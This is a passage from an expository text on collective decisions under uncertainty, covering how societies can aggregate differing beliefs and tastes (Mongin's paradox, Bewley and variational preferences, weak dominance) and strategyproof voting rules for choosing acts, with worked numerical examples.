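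Multiplication favours the coin toss in the original case because it rewards equality. Adding rescaled expected utilities does not favour it, since the library, the pool and the coin toss all score 1. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, keep the scale from 0 to 1 but replace fixed weights with a set of possible weights. Society scores each act by the lowest weighted sum that any weights in the set give it. If Ann's weight can be anything from one-third to two-thirds and Bob has the rest, the library and the pool each score one-third and the coin toss scores one-half. A set that contains only equal weights gives the same ranking as addition. If the set contains every possible division of the weight, society considers only the person with the lowest expected utility.

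## Social preferences that break Savage's postulates

Weaker unanimity conditions let society reject an act that everyone prefers. To avoid this, society must instead relax the demands on its own preferences. It could let its utility vary with the state, give up P2, leave some pairs of acts unranked, or sometimes reject an act that is better in every state.

### A social utility that varies with the state

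A society that adds up its members' subjective expected utilities satisfies the Pareto principle, but its choices do not determine its probabilities. With Ann and Bob's original beliefs, the library contributed 0.8 to the total if interest rates fell and 0.2 if they did not, and the pool contributed 0.3 and 0.7. An analyst can write each of these numbers as a probability times a utility, using any probability of a fall strictly between 0 and 1.

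| Society's probability that rates fall | Library, rates fall | Library, rates do not fall | Pool, rates fall | Pool, rates do not fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.67 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |

All three rows describe the same ranking of acts. Ann's probability makes the utility of the library constant and Bob's makes the utility of the pool constant, but no probability makes both constant.

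*The paradox of the Bayesian experts and state-dependent utility theory* (Mongin, 1998) showed that the impossibility disappears if society's utility can vary freely with the state. The weights on people's expected utilities can be any positive numbers, but each person's weight must be the same in every state.

But if a forecaster convinces the town that interest rates have a 40% chance of falling, the town has no social probability to replace with the new figure. Mongin therefore found this solution unimpressive, writing that "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox".

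The paradox returns, in a weaker form, once imaginary choices determine society's probabilities. Suppose Ann, Bob and society also compare acts on the assumption that rates have a one-half chance of falling, and society respects unanimity in these comparisons too. In the imaginary choices, Ann values the library equally in both states and Bob values the pool equally in both. Society's utilities for the library and the pool must therefore be in the same ratio in both states. But if Ann and Bob have weights a₁ and a₂ in the real choices, those ratios are

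0.8a₁ : 0.3a₂ if rates fall, and 0.2a₁ : 0.7a₂ if they do not.

The ratios are equal only if one of the weights is zero, so the town must again ignore Ann or Bob, even though its utility can vary with the state.

A similar result holds for tastes. If nobody's tastes vary from state to state within an event, and people's probabilities for its states are linearly independent, society must copy one person's tastes within that event. If society respects only unanimous indifference, it can instead reverse that person's tastes. Society might therefore have to copy one person's beliefs about some states and another person's tastes in others. Schervish and Kadane (1991) likewise found that two people can reach a compromise only under very restrictive conditions, even if utilities may depend on the state.

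Society has more options when the group is larger. In Mongin's example with three people and three states, each person assigns zero probability to a different state. Society assigns each state a probability of one-third and does not adopt any one person's tastes. This is possible because the three people's utilities are not independent in any of the states.

### Giving society more states

Billot and Vergopoulos (2014), in *Utilitarianism with Prior Heterogeneity*, keep both expected utility and unanimity by changing what counts as a state for society. In their example, a father can pay for a three-year degree for each of his two children, or for eight years of study for whichever child does better in the next school test. Each child's utility is the number of years they spend at university. Both are pessimistic and give themselves a one-third chance of winning, so each expects 8/3 (about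 2.67) years from the eight-year plan and prefers the three-year degrees. But the eight-year plan provides eight years in total whoever wins, while the two three-year degrees provide six.

Billot and Vergopoulos let the father use a separate state for each child's opinion. He multiplies the children's probabilities as if their opinions were independent.

| Winner in the daughter's opinion | Winner in the son's opinion | Father's probability | Daughter's years | Son's years |
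|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | Daughter | 2/9 | 8 | 0 |
| Daughter | Son | 1/9 | 8 | 8 |
| Son | Daughter | 4/9 | 0 | 0 |
| Son | Son | 2/9 | 0 | 8 |

If the father gives the children equal weight, the eight-year plan has an expected utility of 8/3 and the short degrees have 3, so he chooses the short degrees, as his children wish. In general, this method gives the same result as a weighted sum of people's own expected utilities.

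The father now has a single belief and a state-independent utility, but his belief is not about the test. In the most probable row, neither child goes to university, which cannot happen under the plan. He has no probability of his daughter winning that he could use to decide, for example, whether to rent her a room near the university.

### Tossing a coin for an indivisible good

Adding up expected utilities satisfies P2, but the economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a fair society might want to violate P2. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a medicine and there is only one dose. Each has a utility of 1 with the dose and 0 without it, and society does not care who gets it. Society can give the dose to one of them or toss a fair coin.

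| Act | Heads | Tails | Ann's SEU | Bob's SEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann | Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Give it to Bob | Bob | Bob | 0 | 1 |
| Toss, heads for Ann | Ann | Bob | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Toss, heads for Bob | Bob | Ann | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every act gives a total utility of 1, so a society that adds utilities is indifferent between them. Diamond thought a society could reasonably prefer to toss the coin, because that gives both people a chance.

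This preference violates P2 because what society wants on tails depends on what would have happened on heads. Society wants Bob to get the dose on tails if Ann gets it on heads, and Ann to get it on tails if Bob gets it on heads. The ex ante Pareto principle does not rank the coin toss against giving Ann the dose for certain, since Ann prefers the certain dose and Bob prefers the toss. Sprumont's rule of multiplying expected utilities also gives Diamond's ranking, just as it favoured a coin toss between the library and the pool.

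Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who decide for society should be at least as rational as people who decide for themselves, and so should not be exempt from the postulates. He doubted that tossing a coin made the allocation fairer. Even if it did, he thought the toss was superfluous, because the lottery of birth had already given everyone an equal chance of being in either position.

The second part of this reply depends on the imaginary lottery that Harsanyi's impartial observer faces. A patient who doesn't get the medicine may not accept an imaginary lottery as a substitute for a real one. A defender of P2 could instead say that "Ann gets the dose after a fair draw" and "Ann gets the dose because an official chose her" are different outcomes. That would explain the preference for the coin, but like Savage's more detailed outcomes, it creates impossible constant acts. One such act would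 have to give Ann the dose "after a fair draw" even in states where no draw was held.

Diamond's society also faces a problem after the toss. Suppose the coin lands heads. If the town applies the same preference to the choices that remain, it would rather toss again than give Ann the dose, and the same would be true after every toss. To stop, it must take into account that Bob has already had his chance, so it can no longer choose by looking only at what may still happen.

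### Why giving up P2 is not enough

Diamond's preference for the toss violates statewise dominance as well as P2. Society considers it equally good for Ann or Bob to have the dose, so in each state the toss is no better than giving the dose to Ann. *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015) shows that dropping P2 while keeping statewise dominance does not help.

Zuber considers all preferences that satisfy three conditions:

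- They are complete, transitive and continuous.
- They satisfy statewise dominance. If f's outcome is at least as good as g's in every state, f is at least as good as g, and it is strictly better if its outcome is better in some state.
- They satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom for lotteries with known odds.

These are much weaker than Savage's postulates. They allow the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn problem and cover many theories of ambiguity, including versions of the maxmin rule. Zuber assumes that for each person there are two outcomes between which only that person has a preference. If society and all its members have preferences of this kind and society satisfies strong Pareto, all members must maximise subjective expected utility and have the same beliefs. Society then maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

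The reason is easiest to see in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each state, where each cell contains that person's utility in that state. The Pareto principle requires society to trade off the cells within a row as that person does, whatever the other rows contain. Statewise dominance lets society judge each column independently of the others. A ranking that satisfies both must add up a value for each cell, which restores the separability that society was trying to avoid.

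The theorem also rules out groups whose members share beliefs but dislike unknown odds. Suppose Ann and Bob both think the chance that interest rates will fall could be anything from 20% to 80%, and both use the maxmin rule. They compare the conditional plan with a small centre worth 0.3 to each.

| Act | Total if rates fall | Total if they do not | Ann's lowest SEU | Bob's lowest SEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
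| Library if rates fall, pool if not | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Small centre | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Ann and Bob both prefer the small centre, although the plan has a higher total utility in each state. Ann judges the plan as if the chance of a fall were 20%, and Bob as if it were 80%. Adding their utilities cancels out the uncertainty that worries each of them.

Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*, call a related problem *spurious hedging*. They imagine a country where the sea may warm by two to four degrees. An expensive device would save the fish if the sea warmed by three degrees or more, but would reduce the catch if it warmed by less. The companies that would build the device want it for the business, and the fishing industry wants it as protection against the worst case. But the industry would no longer want the device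 if a treaty let the country's boats use a neighbour's safe waters after a large rise in temperature, so its support depends partly on what other protection it has.

### Leaving some acts unranked

Savage's first postulate requires society to rank every pair of acts. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a theory without this requirement. A person with *Bewley preferences* has a utility function u and a set P of probability measures that they consider plausible. They weakly prefer f to g exactly when

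E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p in P.

If one act has higher expected utility under some measures in P and the other act has higher expected utility under others, the person does not rank the two acts. When P contains only one measure, the person maximises subjective expected utility.

Being unable to rank two acts is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose someone thinks the chance that interest rates will fall is between 40% and 50%. They cannot rank "library if rates fall" against a 45% chance of the library. If they were indifferent, they would prefer a 46% chance of the library to "library if rates fall", but they cannot rank those two either.

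Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, apply the Pareto principle to such preferences. If everyone weakly prefers f to g under all the probabilities they consider plausible, society must do so under all of its own. Their first theorem uses the same assumption about diverse tastes as Zuber's. It states that society satisfies this principle if and only if

u₀ = Σ cᵢuᵢ + b, and P₀ ⊆ Pᵢ for every person i with cᵢ > 0,

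where the weights cᵢ are not negative and at least one is positive. Society adds up utilities as in Harsanyi's theorem, and it may use only probabilities that everyone with a positive weight considers plausible.

Suppose Ann's set for a fall in interest rates is [0.4, 0.6] and Bob's is [0.3, 0.5]. The residents have the same tastes as before, and both have positive weight. Two comparisons show what the town may believe:

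1. Ann thinks "library if rates fall" is at least as good as a 40% chance of the library. Bob does not care about the library, so the town must agree with Ann. All of the town's probabilities must therefore be at least 0.4.
2. Bob thinks a 50% chance of the pool is at least as good as "pool if rates fall". Ann does not care about the pool, so the town must agree with Bob. All of its probabilities must therefore be at most 0.5.

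The town's set must lie within [0.4, 0.5]. Any non-empty closed interval in this range will do, including a single number. The principle then holds for all other acts. If Ann and Bob each prefer f under every probability they consider plausible, they both prefer it at 0.45, for example, and f also has the higher weighted sum of their expected utilities at that probability.

This also removes the usual cases of spurious unanimity. When the two sets overlap, residents who both prefer an act in this strong sense would still prefer it if they shared a belief.

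If Ann's set were [0.7, 0.9] and Bob's were [0.2, 0.4], the same reasoning would require the town's probabilities to be at least 0.7 and at most 0.4, so the town would have to give Ann or Bob zero weight. Mongin's original impossibility is the case in which each person's set contains a single measure. In that case, allowing society to leave acts unranked does not help, because the theorem leaves society with one person's belief and a complete ranking.

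Under the theorem, residents who claim to be precise have more influence on the town's belief than residents with the same evidence who admit to being unsure. If Ann gave a single probability of 0.45 while Bob kept his range, the town would have to adopt 0.45 or ignore her.

When the sets do not overlap, Danan and colleagues restrict the principle to *common-taste acts*. Two acts are common-taste acts if everyone ranks their possible outcomes, and lotteries over those outcomes, in the same way. For instance, if Ann and Bob both prefer a tax cut to no tax cut, then any two acts that can have only these results are common-taste acts for them.

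Their second theorem assumes there are two outcomes that everyone ranks in the same strict order. Society satisfies the restricted principle if and only if its utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, as before, and each of its probability measures is a weighted average of measures that individuals consider plausible. The averages can use different weights.

| Ann's set | Bob's set | Society under the full principle | Society under the restricted principle |
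|---|---|---|---|
| [0.4, 0.6] | [0.3, 0.5] | within [0.4, 0.5] | within [0.3, 0.6] |
| [0.7, 0.9] | [0.2, 0.4] | must exclude one person | within [0.2, 0.9] |

The restricted principle never excludes anyone, but it gives little guidance when people disagree. With the sets in the last row, the town could use a single probability of 0.2 or 0.9, or the whole range between them. A wide range leaves many acts unranked, and the residents' preferences do not determine which single number to use.

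A society that has to act can complete its ranking afterwards. Danan and colleagues show that almost any consistent way of doing this scores each act by a mixture of its lowest and highest expected utility:

V(f) = α(f) × lowest + (1 − α(f)) × highest.

The number α(f) measures how cautiously society treats the act. If the town's range is [0.4, 0.5] and the library is worth 1, "library if rates fall" scores 0.4 with complete caution, 0.5 with no caution, and 0.45 halfway between. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* gives society the most cautious rule from the start, for members who all maximise expected utility. Complete caution brings back ambiguity aversion and the violations of P2 that come with it.

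### When some probabilities are more plausible than others

A Bewley set treats a probability as either plausible or not. Real people may consider a range possible but find its middle more plausible than its ends. Nakamura represents this with *variational Bewley preferences*, which give each probability measure p an allowance c(p). The person weakly prefers f to g exactly when

E_p[u(f)] + c(p) ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p.

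More plausible measures have smaller allowances. The most plausible measures have an allowance of zero, so f must be at least as good as g under each of them. Under a less plausible measure, f can be somewhat worse. Bewley preferences are the special case in which every allowance is either zero or infinite.

Nakamura proves that under the ordinary Pareto principle, society's utility is again a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its allowance must satisfy

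c₀(p) ≥ cᵢcᵢ(p) for every person i and every p,

where the first cᵢ is the person's weight and cᵢ(p) is their allowance. Society's most plausible measures must therefore be among the most plausible measures of everyone with a positive weight.

Suppose Ann's and Bob's ranges are still [0.4, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.5], but Ann considers 0.5 most plausible and Bob 0.4. Ann's allowance is 10(q − 0.5)² within her range and Bob's is 10(q − 0.4)² within his, where q is the probability of a fall. Each allowance is infinite outside that person's range. If both people have a weight of 1, the town's allowance must be at least as large as each of theirs.

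| Probability of a fall | Ann's allowance | Bob's allowance | Town's allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.1 | 0 | at least 0.1 |
| 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.025 | at least 0.025 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.1 | at least 0.1 |

The town's allowance is never below 0.025, so it has no most plausible probability. Such a town would consider an outcome at least as good as one that is better by 0.02, which violates statewise dominance. Changing the weights helps only if one of them is zero, so the town must exclude Ann or Bob, even though their ranges overlap and their most plausible values differ by only 0.1. It would have to do the same if they differed by 0.001.

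The same condition appears in work on trade. Nakamura reports that when total wealth is certain, people with complete and transitive versions of these preferences must share a most plausible probability to reach an efficient allocation without betting.

Variational Bewley preferences also need not be transitive. The allowance applies separately to each comparison, so a person may accept each of two small changes but reject the two together. If society's preferences must be transitive, they have to be ordinary Bewley preferences, and everyone who counts must consider each of society's probabilities most plausible.

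### Respecting people who withhold judgement

Under the ordinary Pareto principle, a person who cannot rank two acts can prevent a unanimous preference, but their indecision has no other effect. Kurata and Nakamura's *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* adds a principle that also takes indecision into account. If nobody considers act f at least as good as act g, whether because they prefer g or because they cannot decide, society must not consider f at least as good as g either.

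In their example, two politicians are considering a reform. The status quo is worth 0 to both. In state A, the reform is worth 30 to the first and −70 to the second, and in state B these values are swapped. Both think the probability of state A is between 20% and 80%.

| Probability of state A | First politician | Second politician | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −50 | 10 | −40 |
| 50% | −20 | −20 | −40 |
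| 80% | 10 | −50 | −40 |

Neither politician can judge the status quo to be at least as good as the reform, because each thinks the reform might turn out well for them. The new principle therefore forbids society from judging it so. But with equal weights, the reform totals −40 whatever the probability. This unanimity is again spurious, because the politicians' doubts about the status quo come from opposite ends of the set of probabilities they share.

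Kurata and Nakamura prove that when tastes are diverse, the principle can hold only if everyone with a positive weight has the same single probability measure, or if only one person has a positive weight. The first condition is not met if people share only a range of probabilities.

They avoid this result by restricting the principle to common-taste acts. The restricted principle holds if and only if two conditions are met. Society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Society's set must also be large enough that, for any selection of one plausible measure from each person's set, it contains some weighted average of the selected measures.

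Suppose both politicians now gain 30 from the reform in state A and lose 70 in state B, so the reform is worthwhile only if A has a probability of at least 70%. The first politician thinks this probability is between 60% and 80%, and is undecided. The second thinks it is between 20% and 30%, and opposes the reform. Danan and colleagues' common-taste principle would allow society to use a probability of 80% and adopt the reform. The new principle does not, because it requires society's set to contain some probability between 30%, the second politician's highest, and 60%, the first's lowest.

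The restricted principle also requires society to include every probability that all its members consider plausible. Ann's set is [0.4, 0.6] and Bob's is [0.3, 0.5], so the town's set must include all of [0.4, 0.5]. The ordinary Pareto principle allows nothing outside that interval, so the two principles together determine the town's set exactly. The town can no longer choose the single probability 0.45 for convenience, and it has to remain undecided about some acts because its residents are undecided about them.

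Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study people who know the odds but are unsure of their own tastes. Each person has a set of utility functions instead of a set of probabilities. In this setting, the unrestricted principle does not lead to dictatorship, provided there are two outcomes that every utility function in every set ranks in the same strict order. The principle requires that, whichever utility function we pick from each person's set, society's set contains a weighted sum of the ones we picked.

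### Between unanimity and statewise dominance

Ceron and Vergopoulos keep a complete ranking but weaken both the Pareto principle and statewise dominance. In the duel, the Pareto principle favours the fight, but statewise dominance rules it out. With the father and his children, the Pareto principle favours two short degrees, while statewise dominance favours eight years for one child. Ceron and Vergopoulos think many people would follow statewise dominance in the duel and the Pareto principle in the choice of degrees.

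Their *weak dominance* condition applies only where the two principles agree. Society must weakly prefer f to g if everyone does and if, in every state, society considers f's outcome at least as good as g's. They combine this with completeness, transitivity, continuity, independence and some technical conditions. Society must then score acts by

V(f) = γ Σ αᵢSEUᵢ(f) + (1 − γ) Σ p₀(s)u₀(f(s)),

where γ is between 0 and 1 and the weights αᵢ are not negative and sum to one. The first part averages people's expected utilities using their own beliefs. The second is an expected utility that uses society's belief p₀. If γ is above zero, u₀ must be the average of individual utilities with the same weights αᵢ. The formula treats the planner like one more citizen, with average tastes, a separate belief and a weight of 1 − γ.

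With equal weights for the people involved and γ = 0.8, the formula gives these results:

| Act | Average of people's own SEUs | SEU with society's belief | Score | Score of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duel | 0.10 | −2 | −0.32 | **0** (no duel) |
| Eight years for one child | 2.67 | 4 | 2.93 | **3** (two short degrees) |
| Library if rates fall, pool if not | 0.75 | 0.5 | **0.70** | 0.60 (community centre) |

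The last row uses Ann and Bob's original probabilities. Society's belief makes no difference in any of these cases, because each act has the same total in every state.

This society violates the full Pareto principle when it rejects the duel that both men want, and violates full statewise dominance when it chooses the short degrees, which provide less education in every state. Ceron and Vergopoulos show that, when tastes are diverse and the people who count have different beliefs, society satisfies the full Pareto principle only if γ is 1, and full statewise dominance only if γ is 0.

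The conditions do not determine γ. With any value between 3/4 and 20/21, society forbids the duel and the father chooses the short degrees, but this range depends on the details of the two examples. If each child thought their chance of winning was 37% instead of one-third, the longer plan would be worth 2.96 years to each, and both would still prefer the short degrees. The father would then choose the short degrees only if γ were above about 0.96, but a society with such a high γ would allow the duel.

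## Voting rules for acts that reward honest reports

The rules discussed so far rank acts as if society already knew what people believe and want. In practice it has to ask them, and they may lie. When the coastal town averaged its residents' reports, David got the sea wall he wanted by pretending to be certain of a surge.

A social choice function is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their beliefs or utilities. For every person, every lie they could tell and every list of reports from the others,

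SEU(act chosen if the person is honest) ≥ SEU(act chosen if the person lies),

where both sides use the person's true belief and true utility. Since this holds whatever the others report, nobody has to guess whether the others are honest.

### Why the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the best-known theorem about honest voting. As Saporiti states it, if there are at least three possible results and people may rank them in any way, every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship.

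Acts satisfy the first condition but not the second. With two states and three outcomes there are nine acts, which can be strictly ordered in 362,880 ways. Bahel and Sprumont (2017), in *Strategyproof Choice of Acts*, point out that only 96 of these orders fit subjective expected utility. There are six ways to rank the outcomes and two ways to rank the states by likelihood. Each of the twelve combinations allows only eight rankings of the acts, and the exact probabilities and the utility of the middle outcome determine which one a person has. P2 alone rules out many of the other orders.

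A strategyproof rule for acts therefore has to deter far fewer lies, and Gibbard and Satterthwaite's conclusion no longer follows. But restricting preferences in this way does not always help much. Gibbard, Aanund Hylland and others showed that a strategyproof rule for choosing lotteries must be a *random dictatorship* if it never gives a positive chance to an outcome that everyone likes less than some other outcome. Each person has a fixed chance of being chosen as dictator, whatever anyone reports, and society gets the dictator's favourite outcome. For example, the town could toss a coin and open Ann's library on heads and Bob's pool on tails.

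### Who decides in each state

*Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts* shows that acts allow more flexible rules. Its theorem assumes finitely many states, at least three outcomes and people who are never indifferent between two different acts. At first, the paper also assumes that every conceivable act is available.

Besides strategyproofness, the theorem requires *unanimity*, which means that society must choose an act if it is everyone's favourite. A person's favourite act is always the constant act that yields their favourite outcome, so the condition applies only when everyone has the same favourite outcome. It is much weaker than the ex ante Pareto principle. Pianella (2020), in *Compromise and strategyproof social choice under uncertainty*, notes that when people's favourites differ, unanimity even allows society to choose an outcome that everyone ranks below another.

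Under these conditions the rule must be a *top selection*. In each state, society gets some person's favourite outcome. The person may differ from state to state, and people's beliefs can affect who decides where, but their utilities cannot. The rule divides the states into blocks and assigns the states within each block in one of three ways:

- *Constant.* Each state has a fixed decision-maker, whatever anyone believes.
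- *Bilaterally dictatorial.* One person picks the event they consider most likely from a fixed menu and decides there. A second person decides in the rest of the block.
- *Bilaterally consensual.* Two people each start with one part of the block. They swap if each thinks the other's part is more likely than their own, and otherwise keep what they have.

For the second method, no event on the menu may contain another, since nobody would pick the smaller one. Each state in the block must belong to at least one event on the menu, but not to all of them.

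Within a block, only people's beliefs conditional on that block matter. Suppose the town does not know whether it will receive a grant or whether the summer will be wet. In the first block, where the grant arrives, Ann and Bob could divide wet and dry summers between them. In the second, where it does not, Carol decides alone. To divide the summers, the town would ask Ann and Bob how likely a wet summer is given that the grant arrives. With enough blocks, a rule can use everybody's beliefs.

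### How an exchange works

Suppose there is just one block, with two states, rain and dry. If it rains, Ann decides, and if it is dry, Bob does. As before, Ann cares only about the library and Bob only about the pool. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 30% and Bob thinks it is 80%.

| Plan | Ann's SEU | Bob's SEU |
|---|---|---|
| Library if it rains, pool if it is dry | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Pool if it rains, library if it is dry | 0.7 | 0.8 |

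Ann expects dry weather and Bob expects rain, so they swap and both are better off. The rule lets them swap only in this case:

| Ann thinks more likely | Bob thinks more likely | Ann decides in | Bob decides in |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | rain | rain | dry weather |
| rain | dry weather | rain | dry weather |
| dry weather | dry weather | rain | dry weather |
| dry weather | rain | dry weather | rain |

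If Ann claimed to expect rain, she would block the swap and get 0.3 instead of 0.7. If she really did expect rain, lying would only risk losing the state she wanted to keep. The same goes for Bob.

Ann's motives don't depend on what Bob wants. If she decides in event E and values Bob's favourite at w, her expected utility is

P(E) + (1 − P(E))w.

This rises with P(E) whenever w is below 1, so she always wants the more likely event. She also has no reason to lie about her favourite outcome, because her answer affects only the state where she decides. The same formula explains the bilaterally dictatorial method. If Ann can choose to decide in rain, cloud or sunshine, and Bob decides in the other two, she does best to choose the weather she thinks most likely.

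Bahel and Sprumont add that all these rules also resist collusion, since the members of a group can never all gain by lying together.

For the exchange, the town only needs to know which event each person considers more likely, not by how much. The reported probabilities also don't have to be beliefs. Someone who enjoys everything half as much in the rain can report the probabilities that Savage would infer from their bets, and the rule will serve their preferences equally well.

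For two people, the swap can only improve on a fixed assignment of states, but in a larger town it can hurt bystanders. If Carol expects rain and wants the library, she is worse off when Ann and Bob swap, and she has no say in their block.

The problem has the same mathematical form as dividing indivisible objects. A state corresponds to an object, and a person's probability for the state corresponds to the object's value to them. For two people, the theorem therefore also describes every strategyproof way of dividing objects when a bundle's value is the sum of the values of its objects.

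### Why each block involves only two people

A rule can reward lying if one person's beliefs determine which of two others decides in each state. In an example from Bahel and Sprumont, with names and weather added here, Emma reports which of three kinds of weather is most likely, and her answer determines who decides under each kind.

| Emma's answer | Who decides if it rains | Who decides if it is cloudy | Who decides if it is sunny |
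|---|---|---|---|
| rain | Emma | Frank | Grace |
| cloud | Grace | Emma | Frank |
| sun | Frank | Grace | Emma |

Emma thinks there is a 52% chance of rain, a 12% chance of cloud and a 36% chance of sun. She and Frank have the same favourite outcome, and Grace's favourite is the one Emma likes least. If Emma reports her beliefs honestly, she or Frank will choose the outcome if it is rainy or cloudy, so she has a 64% chance of getting her favourite. If she claims that sun is most likely, she or Frank will choose the outcome if it is rainy or sunny, and her chance rises to 88%.

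Emma cares about Frank's states as well as her own because they want the same thing. A strategyproof rule must therefore prevent people from raising the probability of the states assigned to any group that includes them, since the whole group might share their favourite. Bahel and Sprumont use this to show what happens when someone changes their report just enough to reverse the order of two events, A and B, that cannot both occur. Either the assignment stays the same, or the person exchanges exactly those two events with one other person. The rest of the proof builds the constant, dictatorial and consensual methods from these small exchanges.

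### Why states cannot be treated separately

An act is a combination of outcomes, one for each state, and SEU preferences are separable across states. In 1999, Michel Le Breton and Arunava Sen proved a general form of a standard result for many problems of this kind. If people's preferences over combinations are separable and sufficiently varied, a strategyproof rule must consist of a separate strategyproof rule for each component.

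Applying this to acts would rule out the exchange between Ann and Bob. The rule for rain would use only people's rankings of outcomes in the rain, and the rule for dry weather only their rankings in dry weather. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, each state would then have a fixed dictator. In the exchange, who chooses the outcome for rain depends on how likely people think rain is, which neither state's rule could take into account.

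Le Breton and Sen's result does not apply to SEU preferences because it requires that any ranking of outcomes in one state can go with any ranking in another. For example, someone would have to be able to prefer the library when it rains and the pool when it is dry, which P3 forbids. The additional rules for acts exist only because utility does not vary with the state.

Suppose Ann instead valued the library at 1 in any weather, and the pool at 0 in the rain but 0.9 in dry weather. She still thinks the chance of rain is 30%. If she swaps, she gets the pool in the rain and the library in dry weather, worth 0.7. If she claims to expect rain, she gets the library in the rain and the pool in dry weather, worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93, so she would lie about the chance of rain.

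### No room for compromise

Top selection has a serious drawback. Suppose the town could also open a community centre, which Ann and Bob both value at 0.99. Each still values their own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0.

| Plan | Ann's SEU | Bob's SEU |
|---|---|---|
| Pool if it rains, library if it is dry | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Community centre in any weather | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A strategyproof and unanimous rule cannot choose the centre here, because it is nobody's favourite. Raising the centre's value to 0.999 would not change this, since under the theorem the only information about utilities the rule can use is each voter's favourite.

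A rule is ex ante efficient if it never chooses an act when another is better for everyone. Bahel and Sprumont conclude that no rule of this kind is efficient except dictatorship, where any change would make things worse for the dictator. Under every other rule, there are beliefs at which at least two people each decide the outcome in some state. If those people have different favourite outcomes, and everyone likes some compromise almost as much as their own favourite, then everyone would prefer the compromise to the act the rule chooses. How much this counts against the rules depends on the weight one gives the ex ante Pareto principle when beliefs differ. But the principle's critics should also be troubled, because Ann and Bob would both prefer the centre at any shared probability of rain between 1% and 99%.

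One could try to repair the rule by letting people accept a compromise. Suppose Ann chooses the outcome if it rains and Bob chooses if it is dry, except that the town opens the centre whenever both prefer it. They agree that the chance of rain is 40%. A car park is a fourth possible outcome.

| | Library | Pool | Centre | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Bob's utility | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

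If Ann is honest, the alternative to the centre is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 to Bob, so he refuses the compromise and Ann gets 0.4. But if she claims that her favourite is the car park, the alternative is worth only 0.6 to Bob. He then accepts the centre and Ann gets 0.9, so the exception gives her a reason to threaten Bob with a false report.

A rule can sometimes choose a compromise if it does not have to be unanimous. The town could fix two acts in advance, "centre in any weather" and "library if it rains, pool if it is dry", and choose the centre unless both residents prefer the other act. Neither resident can gain by lying, because the choice is between two fixed acts. But even if both residents like the library best, the town cannot open it in every state. Pianella studies what else is possible without unanimity when there are two people, three outcomes and two states, and argues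 that the resulting rules are a different way of making social choices rather than a variation on top selection.

### When the available outcomes depend on the state

So far every outcome has been possible in every state. *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts* also covers cases where some outcomes are unavailable in some states, such as when an airport site might turn out to be unusable. In a given state, each decision-maker then picks their favourite available outcome. The constant method still works for any block, but the two methods that use beliefs work only if every state in the block has the same available outcomes.

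The online appendix to *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts* proves this by constructing manipulations like the following. Suppose Ann and Bob both like an outdoor festival best, but the town can hold it only in dry weather. If it rains, the town must choose between the library, which Ann values at 0.5, and the pool, which she values at 0. Ann again starts with rain and Bob with dry weather, and their beliefs are as before.

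| Ann's report | If it rains | If it is dry | Ann's SEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry weather is more likely (true) | Bob chooses the pool | Ann chooses the festival | 0.70 |
| Rain is more likely (false) | Ann chooses the library | Bob chooses the festival | **0.85** |

Ann does not need to control the choice for dry weather, because Bob would choose the festival too. She wants to control the choice in the state where they disagree, even though she thinks that state is less likely. When the same outcomes are available in every state, they disagree by the same amount in each one, so which state she wants to control depends only on how likely she thinks each state is.

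### Rules that ignore names

Top selections treat people unequally. They might give Ann the first claim on rain and Bob the first claim on dry weather, or leave Carol out. A rule is *anonymous* if the result stays the same when people swap reports. No anonymous rule is both strategyproof and unanimous when everyone maximises SEU.

Bahel (2024), in *Anonymous and Strategy-Proof Voting under Subjective Expected Utility Preferences*, therefore weakens unanimity to *range-unanimity*. For each state, he considers only the outcomes that the rule sometimes chooses there. If everyone has the same favourite among the acts that can be built from these outcomes, the rule must choose it. He proves that an anonymous, strategyproof and range-unanimous rule splits the states into blocks. In each block, the rule either always gives the same outcome or uses only two outcomes, which the designer has fixed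 in advance.

His example is a group of ten friends who are planning a reunion without knowing the weather. In cloudy or sunny weather they might choose between the beach and an amusement park. In rain, snow or wind they might choose between films and volleyball. There are four kinds of two-outcome rule:

- *Simple.* The friends go to the beach in both cloud and sun if at least six prefer it, and otherwise to the park. Beliefs play no part.
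- *Quasi-dictatorial.* If nobody prefers films, the group plays volleyball in all three kinds of bad weather, and if two or more prefer films, it watches films in all three. If exactly one person prefers films, that person says which weather is most likely, and the group watches films only in that weather.
- *Dyadic.* If at least seven friends prefer the beach they go there, and if at most three do they go to the park. With four, five or six, all ten vote between "beach if cloudy, park if sunny" and the reverse. The first plan wins if it gets at least six votes.
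- *Iso-filtering.* The group holds different votes depending on how many people prefer each activity, and the weather that is open to a vote changes as the number rises.

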